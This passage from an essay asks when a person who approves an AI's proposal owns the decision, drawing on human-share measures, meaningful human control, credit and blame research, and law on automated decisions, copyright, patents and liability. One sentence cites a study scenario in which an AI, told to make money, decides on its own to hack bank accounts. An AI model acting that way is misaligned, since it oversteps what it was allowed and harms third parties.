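H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's output is known. The human share is 0 if the output fully determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of the output.

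At the claims desk, suppose the system recommends grants and refusals equally often, and the officer reverses 5 percent of each at random. Half of all claimants still get a grant, so the uncertainty about the final decision is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision with 95 percent confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits.

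Her share is therefore about 0.29, although she changes only 5 percent of the files (six of 120). It is higher because nobody can tell in advance which six she will change.

In Douer and Meyer's example, a weapon picks out targets and an operator makes the final decision on whether to fire. They assume the operator is rational and knows how good the weapon's classifications are. If the weapon is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other things, her share falls below 20 percent, because it makes sense for her to follow it. If they are equally good, her share is between 40 and 80 percent, and higher when both are poor. Her share can also rise if she and the weapon's designers differ greatly on how bad each kind of mistake is, since she then has a reason to overrule the weapon even though it classifies targets better than she does.

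In one model, it makes no difference whether a weapon waits for its operator's permission or fires unless she stops it, because she has the same information either way. Opt-in and opt-out approval would then be equivalent. But the model assumes a perfectly rational operator who isn't affected by the effort of pressing a button, and real people tend to leave defaults alone.

Douer and Meyer conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since the human may have the final say and still contribute very little. This agrees with what economists found about formal and real authority.

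### What she would have done with a bad proposal

The claims desk example also shows the problem with using this measure for ownership. The officer got her 0.29 by reversing files at random, and if she had tossed a coin for every file, her share would have been 1. Another officer who read every file, found each draft correct on the merits and approved all 120 would have a share of 0, the same as if she had approved them all unread.

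Douer and Meyer could reply that a rational officer would never reverse files at random. They assume rationality in the weapons example, but they say the general model doesn't need it. Assuming rationality also doesn't raise the share of the careful officer who agrees every time. The general formula sets aside everything the automation has taken in, not just its recommendation. If she works only from the system's summary and applies a fixed rule of her own, her verdict can be predicted from the summary, so her share is 0 even when she overrules the draft.

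A better measure would be how much more often an officer reverses a wrong draft than a sound one. The table compares the two, assuming the wrong drafts are spread evenly between grants and refusals.

| Officer | Share of uncertainty | Reversal rate for wrong drafts minus rate for sound ones |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses 5 percent at random | 0.29 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for every file | 1 | 0 |
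| Reverses exactly the 5 percent that are wrong | 0.29 | 1 |
| Judges equally well, but gets only sound drafts | 0 | 1, if some drafts had been wrong |

The last two officers differ only in the drafts they happened to receive. It would be strange if an officer owned fewer of her decisions because the system gave her better drafts. So ownership depends on what an approver would have done with a bad proposal as well as on what she changed.

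For ownership, a "bad" proposal has to be bad by the approver's own standards. An officer might catch every departure from a rule she thinks is absurd and applies only out of fear, but her skill at this doesn't make the decisions express her own view.

How much of a decision is hers also depends on how bad a proposal would have to be before she stopped it. A woman who would turn down only a job in Antarctica has left almost everything about the move to her assistant. If she would turn down any job that left her father alone, paid too little to live on or was far from the sea, her standards explain much more of the result. So one reasonable way to judge how much of a decision a person owns is to ask how many other proposals she would have approved. The fewer there are, and the more this is due to what she cares about, the more of the decision is hers. By this standard, the woman who could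 only accept or reject her contract owns little of the decision about its length, because she would have approved anything between 0 and 8 years.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people, not computers, should remain in control of, and morally responsible for, decisions to use lethal force, but nobody had a detailed account of what that required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's view that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that is her own and responds to reasons.

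The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that it would have acted differently if those had been different. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you see Federer win match point in the Wimbledon final and turn off the television, but rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final. Federer goes on to win this year's too. You are right that he won, but you didn't know it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

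A machine can be right by accident in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow. The afternoon refusal may also have been right by accident. Even if the claimant did not qualify, the system counted her two jobs against her, and would have done so if she had left the second one to nurse her dying mother.

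The second condition, tracing, requires a link from the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace the crash to the decision to drink. An officer who finds that the screen never shows her what matters may be able to trace the fault to whoever designed the screen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to, and that designers should make such checks possible.

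This threshold is demanding, and better than merely requiring a person to be present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone can be in the loop, and can make a substantial causal contribution, without being in control. The threshold also doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. A system that renewed unchanged claims by itself could meet it if the system responded to the right reasons and somebody understood it well enough to answer for it.

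A decision can be under meaningful human control without being the approver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of its operator's. A refusal could therefore meet their standard by following the legislature's reasons perfectly, even if the officer who approved it had no idea what those reasons were.

People can also disagree about whether a system passes because they disagree about which reasons are relevant. A minister who wants to discourage people from leaving jobs may think the two jobs were exactly what the system should have responded to. Tracking also comes in degrees, since no system responds correctly every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that we may need to set a threshold for how reliable a system must be for a given purpose, but they don't supply one. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons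 for Meaningful Human Control* that current accounts also contain an ambiguity, which he tries to resolve before applying the idea to design.

The tracing condition may be hard to satisfy in a large organisation. An engineer may understand the model, a manager may have accepted responsibility for its results, and neither may know much about the other's part. If one person must do both, the organisation fails the condition, though it could fix this by requiring the manager to learn how the model works.

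### More blame than credit

How much a person must contribute also depends on whether the result was good or bad. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues point out that carelessness can be enough to make someone blameworthy, while credit takes effort, talent or sacrifice. A student who hands in an exam paper written by ChatGPT deserves little credit if the paper is good, but the lack of effort is no excuse if it contains a libel.

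Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether ordinary people agree. In 2023 they asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin had written the post without AI, or had generated it with either a standard language model or one trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post then either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation, and participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

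Robin received less credit for using a standard model than for using no AI, by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. With a personalised model, the reduction was only 4 to 7 points, and none of these smaller reductions was statistically significant. A programming error left the Singapore sample without a usable no-AI group. Using AI did not significantly reduce blame in any of the three countries, and British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using it.

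Credit and blame were measured on different scales, so we can't conclude much from comparing the two numbers. The better evidence for an asymmetry is that using a standard model lowered credit and left blame the same or higher. Robin also entered the prompts, which is slightly more than an approver does, so people might give an approver even less credit.

The result for the personalised model is harder to interpret. Robin put no more effort into that post than into one from a standard model. Participants may have given credit for the earlier writing, which is reasonable if that writing explains why the new post is good. But the woman's assistant could imitate her style exactly in a letter about a job she doesn't want.

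Having an AI as a partner may also increase a person's share of the blame. In four studies with 1,801 participants, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a harmful mistake when her partner was an AI than when it was another human. This was true even when participants imagined themselves in her position. The paper attributes the effect to people seeing AI as more constrained and so less plausible as a moral agent. The result is compatible with Liu and Li's finding that a reviewer seems less responsible when an AI has done more of the judging. A person who confirms an AI's draft may get less blame than one who judged the case herself, but more than if a colleague had written the draft.

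However, people don't always blame the human. In some of the stories in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second decided on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. People might therefore put much of the blame on an assistant that chose and carried out a harmful plan, even if somebody had told it to get results.

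The asymmetry could be bad for workers. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, Danaher and Nyholm argue that achievement is part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation can produce good results that are nobody's achievement. The officer may get no credit for 114 correct decisions and all the blame for six wrong ones. Approving the AI's proposals could also free her for harder cases in which she can achieve more, but only if the agency gives her the time and power to work on them.

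Neither blame nor credit is a good guide to ownership. The officer who went home early was to blame for a refusal that she didn't own. An officer who refuses a claim after checking the income owns the decision but deserves no particular credit for it, because it was easy. Owning a decision seems to require a greater contribution than being to blame for it, but a smaller one than deserving credit for it. This is one reason people can reasonably hold an approver to account for a decision and still doubt that it was hers.

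### Sharing a decision

If the woman owns only part of the decision, the rest need not belong to her assistant. The Shapley value divides a fixed total, so any share she lacks goes to someone else, but ownership need not work that way. When a couple choose a holiday that both of them want, each can own the whole decision. Frankfurt makes a similar point about responsibility with his example of two people at separate light switches. If either switch would have turned on the light, each person has only a degree of 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, but Frankfurt thinks both can be fully responsible.

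People can also own different parts of one decision. The agency's managers own the income limit, and the officer who thinks it is too low but believes in applying the rules owns its application to this claimant. Together, they own the whole refusal. In the afternoon refusal, perhaps nobody owns the judgment that two lost jobs were a reason to refuse.

Whether an AI could fill such a gap depends on whether it has an evaluative standpoint of its own. The formal measures can't show whether it does. A stuck valve could have a degree of responsibility of 1 for an accident, though nobody would say it owned a decision. Chockler and Halpern also apply their measure to the states of a computer program, and *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) does the same with the Shapley value.

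Parks, in the collection *AI Ethics beyond Compliance* (2025), is more sympathetic to the idea of shared agency. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which part of a human–AI team "really" makes the choice, because action is spread across both. But he also argues that a decision lacks moral legitimacy if it leaves no recognisable human who can apologise, explain or repair the harm. He thinks an AI should work like a prosthesis for the people who care for others. A prosthetic limb, he writes, is valuable because it restores a person's agency, "not because it can walk away on its own". Similarly, an AI can help carers notice a need, just as a car's sensors can help a driver notice a cyclist in her blind spot, but it should not take over the relationship.

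This fits the versions of the job offer example that involve several drafts. The letter proposing a one-year post extended the woman's deliberation, while leaving out the option to renegotiate limited it. She was still the only one who could explain the result to her family.

An AI system might one day have values enough like a person's for it to own a decision. The woman's share would not have to shrink as a result, because she and the system could both own the decision, as the couple do. The system's share would not increase hers either. If she approved the letter without caring what it said, the assistant's wholeheartedness would not make the move any more her own.

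### Where to draw the line

One option is to draw no line and say only that people own their decisions to a greater or lesser degree. This fits most of the cases. The woman owned more of her decision on Saturday than on Thursday, and she owns more of her decision to take the job than of her decision about the contract's length. But the degree depends on several things, including how much the person understood, how many other proposals she would have let through and how far the standards she used are her own, and there is no obvious way to combine these into one score. One officer may understand a file perfectly but only half accept the rule she applies, while another accepts the rule completely but misses a detail. I doubt that either owns more of her decision than the other in any precise sense.

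People also need yes-or-no answers. The woman's sister wants to know whether she has decided to move, and courts have to draw a line even when the underlying differences are gradual.

A single threshold would provide such answers. The most plausible one is low: the proposal's content must have affected, through the person's own standards, whether she approved it. Someone who would have approved the opposite just as readily doesn't meet this threshold. The woman who would turn down only Antarctica does, but it seems too generous to say she decided to move in the same sense as someone who thought about it all weekend. If we raised the threshold to exclude her, we might have to say that a man who orders the first decent thing on the menu hasn't decided what to have for lunch.

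That suggests the threshold rises with the stakes. A glance at the AI's proposal may be enough when choosing lunch, but moving to another city or refusing someone a benefit takes more. Porsdam Mann and colleagues similarly say that standards of credit and responsibility for AI output should depend on how important its use is, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that how reliable a system must be depends on its purpose.

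People make some very serious decisions carelessly, and those decisions are still theirs. A man who proposes marriage on a whim has decided to propose. The high stakes gave him a reason to think harder, and we may think him a fool for not doing so, but they don't stop the decision from being his.

I think the stakes matter in two other ways. A serious decision usually involves more of what a person cares about, so the same quick look leaves more of it to the proposer. The woman can consider everything that matters to her about lunch in a few seconds, but she needs longer to do the same for moving. The stakes also affect what other people can demand before they rely on someone's approval. The woman may decide about her own life on a whim, but the officer may not decide about a claimant's life that way.

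So the threshold for ownership can stay low, with degrees of ownership above it, and the stakes can determine how much ownership an approver ought to have. At the claims desk, the agency might accept a quick check before renewing an unchanged claim, since it can stop the payments later. Before refusing a claim that pays someone's rent, it should want the officer to review the draft closely enough that she would notice if it had the claimant's circumstances wrong. Three minutes may be enough for the renewal but not for the refusal.

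## Where the law sets the minimum human contribution

The agency isn't free to set that standard alone. Legislators, courts and regulators have also had to decide how much a person must contribute before a decision counts as human, or before a picture or an invention counts as theirs. Their answers differ, partly because some rules protect people from decisions that no person considered, while others reward people for creating things. A rule that serves its purpose well can still be a poor guide to whether the decision to move is the woman's.

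### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such an effect. The rule works as a ban, so a claimant doesn't have to invoke it. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if legislation authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. Even then, she should normally be able to get a human to intervene, to give her side and to contest the result.

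Much depends on the word "solely", which Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, calls a long-standing concern. Read literally, it would let an agency escape the ban by having someone click "approve" on every refusal. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines they revised in 2018. They said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in British public bodies, takes the same position and adds that the review should be timely.

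It is hard to say whether the officer's approval of the afternoon refusal would pass. She had the authority to reverse it and may have been competent to do so, but the summary did not show her how much the two jobs counted.

### A score that settles the matter

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on Article 22 in December 2023. A lender had turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and explained broadly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

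In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU was also concerned about who would explain the refusal. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, would have no duty to explain it, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

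The officer is in much the same position as the bank. She signs the refusal, but she can't tell the claimant why the system proposed it. But the ruling might not apply to her decision, because the CJEU ruled on a score that one organisation passes to another, and the agency may run its own system.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering cases in which people took part but followed the score almost every time. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks responded to it. If Law360's reading is correct, the ruling would be a crude test of whether anyone exercised judgment, because people can agree with a system almost every time and still be paying attention. An opinion article, the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*,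 describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2 percent of cases and were right in nearly nine out of ten of them.

The test makes more sense given that Article 22 is meant to protect the person a decision affects. OQ wanted to know why she couldn't get a loan and whether the data behind her score were correct. A bank clerk who sincerely agreed with the score could not have answered either question.

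### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026.

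The Act also makes it matter less whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The ban still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so it could still cover many disability claims. Otherwise, an agency may fully automate a significant decision if it informs the person and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the government wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles and encourage innovation while keeping robust safeguards. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Parliament in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that the change would remove an existing right for every decision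 that doesn't use sensitive data.

The Act does not say what makes human involvement meaningful. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026. Ministers can also make regulations stating that human involvement in particular kinds of case is, or is not, meaningful.

For the intelligence services, the same Act sets a much lower standard. It treats their decisions as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Giving someone an "approve" button and a "reject" button would be enough to avoid that label. Since the wording requires only an opportunity, an opt-out system would apparently be enough too, even if nobody ever used the veto.

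The police may withhold the usual safeguards when they need to, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. In such cases the human contribution can come after the decision has taken effect, as it did when the woman thought about her letter on Saturday.

This gives agencies an incentive to overstate the officer's role in approving a decision. If her approval counts as meaningful involvement, the claimant loses the safeguards that the Act attaches to automated decisions. The claimant would still have some protection because, as LOTI notes, other laws often require human review and transparency for decisions outside these rules.

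### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse what it proposes. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

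These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

When the duties apply, the claims desk will probably need a more informative screen. The officer can already reverse a refusal, but she can't interpret a draft properly if the summary doesn't show what counted against the claimant. Whoever designed the system would then be partly responsible for the afternoon refusal, which makes it harder to use her as a moral crumple zone.

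Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns what overseers are able to do, so an officer with a well-designed interface can still approve every file without reading it. The main exception covers systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Before acting on a match, an organisation must generally have two competent people verify it separately. This rule is meant to prevent mistakes, and two people could confirm a match without either of them deciding what should happen to the person identified.

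The World Economic Forum article summarises related rules that several Asian countries have adopted or proposed. Malaysia's proposed right to human review would require a reviewer with the authority and competence to overrule the machine. The claims officer formally has that authority, but if her supervisor questions every reversal, she has less of it than the rule seems to intend.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts safety and transparency duties on operators of high-impact systems. Singapore's financial regulator has proposed guidelines that would make boards and senior managers answerable for AI-assisted decisions in areas such as lending. That seems fairer than leaving all the responsibility with the person who approves the AI's proposal, since senior managers can change how much time that person has to review it.

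Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, bans obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms that control AI. The article suggests that a firm might break this law by letting its staff rely on AI so much that their judgment weakens. That is a bold reading of a ban on obstruction, and it would make gradual loss of skill a legal problem as well as a personal one.

### Choosing a picture and being its author

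Copyright law is less favorable to people who approve an AI's work. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, listing his AI system as the author and himself only as the owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that American copyright requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* explains that the case leaves open how much human input would be enough, because Thaler claimed no creative role for himself.

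In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that AI output can have copyright protection only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). The Office thinks that prompts alone don't meet this standard with current tools, because they work like instructions to a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare supplies the idea, but the system picks the rhymes and the words. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Office might reach a different conclusion if future tools give users enough control.

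A person can still get copyright protection for the expression she contributes. Mintz (2025) gives the example of an artist who draws an illustration and has an AI system change its colours. She remains the author of whatever is perceptibly hers in the result. People can also claim copyright in creative changes they make to AI output, or in a creative selection and arrangement of it. In 2023 the Office registered the text of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and its author's arrangement of the words and pictures. It excluded the individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney had produced.

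*Allen v. Perlmutter* is the case closest to an approval arrangement. Jason Allen entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times before he had a picture he liked. He then altered it with other software, and it won a prize at a state art competition. The Copyright Office was willing to register his own alterations if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had made. He refused and sued.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that each time Midjourney produced an image, Allen could only accept the whole image or reject it and try again. It compares him to a collector who commissions a painting by giving an artist general directions, looks at several attempts and takes one. Commissioning a painting this way would not make the collector its painter.

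Allen replies that artists can adopt what they did not intend. He cites a 1951 decision about engravings, in which the court remarked that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder might make an accidental variation and "adopt it as his". The government answers that the remark wasn't part of the ruling and that the slip came from the copyist's own hand. In its view, nobody becomes the author of another person's or a machine's expression by approving it. Copyright would then differ from agency law, where a principal can make another person's act her own by ratifying it.

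The brief presents one side's argument. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) describes the case as still pending, with both sides asking the court to decide it without a trial. Even a ruling for the government might settle only part of the question, because the government argues that judges should defer to the Office on how it applied the law to Allen's picture, and that the case doesn't concern newer tools that let people edit an image step by step in plain English.

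Allen has a much stronger claim to own the choice of image than to be its author, because he rejected hundreds of images before approving one. The government cites those repeated attempts as evidence that he lacked control, because he had to keep asking until something acceptable appeared. I think both points are right. Allen's taste explains why he entered this picture in the competition and not the others, but it doesn't explain most of what is in the picture.

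### Having the idea for an invention

American patent law requires an inventor to have conceived the invention, which means forming in her mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or research plan is not enough. The inventor must be able to describe the idea in detail, and it must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could make the invention work without extensive research.

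In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) began applying to AI-assisted inventions a test that courts use for joint inventors, which asks, among other things, whether each person contributed significantly to the conception. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that approach in November 2025. An AI system can't be a joint inventor because it isn't a person, so when a human works alone with one, the only question is whether she conceived the invention. The guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, even when they "generate ideas".

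Suppose a chemist describes a disease to an AI system, and it proposes a molecule and a way to make it. She checks the proposal, sees that it would work and approves it. She now has a complete idea of the invention and could describe it in every detail. But she seems to have learned it rather than conceived it, as if a colleague had told her. The USPTO cites old legal authority that inventors may get information and advice from others, but it doesn't discuss a system that supplies the entire invention.

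Its section on plants comes closer. To patent a new variety, a person must have contributed to creating the plant, recognised that it was unique and reproduced it. Someone who merely finds a remarkable tree in a garden therefore can't patent it, however skilled she is at judging trees. If the same reasoning applies to the chemist, recognising a good molecule isn't enough to patent it either.

She may never have to face the question, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law hasn't changed. They say that both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions, and that a new administration has told examiners to be more flexible. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the new guidance a significant policy shift. Both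 could be right, since an office can change its practice without a change in the law. But the guidance doesn't bind the courts, and a competitor who challenged the chemist's patent could still ask who had the idea.

### Answering for what one signs

Approval counts for much more when a court is deciding whom to hold liable. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, the lawyer Peter LoDuca signed a court filing that a colleague had prepared with ChatGPT. The filing cited decisions that didn't exist, and LoDuca had not checked them. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned them. LoDuca had contributed little beyond his signature, but American court rules treat a signature as a promise that the signer has made reasonable inquiries.

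A person can also risk liability for a picture in which she couldn't claim copyright. Alcon Entertainment, a producer of *Blade Runner 2049*, sued Tesla for displaying an AI-generated image at a product launch. Alcon says the image copied the film. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026) reports that the court declined to dismiss the copyright claim and thought it too early to decide whether the use was fair. Alcon may still lose, but if it wins, Tesla will be liable whether or not anyone there contributed enough to be the picture's author.

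The same tap can therefore have very different results:

| Legal question | Effect of bare approval | Main purpose of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is the decision solely automated? (EU law and the general UK rule) | Not enough if it is a token gesture, but may be enough if the approver has real influence | Protecting the person affected |
| Is the decision entirely automated? (UK intelligence services) | Enough, and so is an unused chance to reject | Limiting automation while leaving the services wide freedom |
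| Is the approver the author? | Not enough, according to the US Copyright Office | Encouraging creative work |
| Is the approver the inventor? | Probably not enough, though the USPTO may not check | Encouraging new inventions |
| Is the approver liable? | Often enough | Compensating victims and making people check |

### What these rules imply about ownership

Copyright and patent law both require a person to do more than say yes, but this doesn't show that a decision must originate in a person to be their own. Those laws grant exclusive rights. If Allen gets copyright in the whole picture, other people can't freely copy it, so it is reasonable to require a substantial contribution from him first. The woman's ownership of her decision to move takes nothing away from anyone, so she can own it without having contributed enough to earn an exclusive right.

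Approving a decision can be enough to make you liable for it without making it your own. Liability rules have a low threshold because somebody has to compensate the victim, and because people read more carefully if they may have to pay. LoDuca's signature made him answerable for the invented cases, but it didn't show that he had any view about them. Similarly, in the afternoon refusal, the agency was liable for a judgment that perhaps nobody owned.

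The rules on automated decisions are more relevant, since they depend on whether a person really took part. Regulators began with the word "solely" but soon had to add conditions about authority, competence and influence, which gives the endorsement view some support. They could see how easily an organisation might satisfy a weaker rule with a person who never thought about the case. A careful approver who knows what she is agreeing to would meet these conditions without having drafted anything.

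Even these rules don't match ownership exactly. The officer who carefully applies an absurd rule, but only out of fear, might count as meaningfully involved because her checks protect claimants, even though she doesn't own the refusals. Ministers can also change by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. If they declared that three minutes with a summary and two buttons was enough, it would be enough in law, even if the officer had formed no opinion about the claimant.
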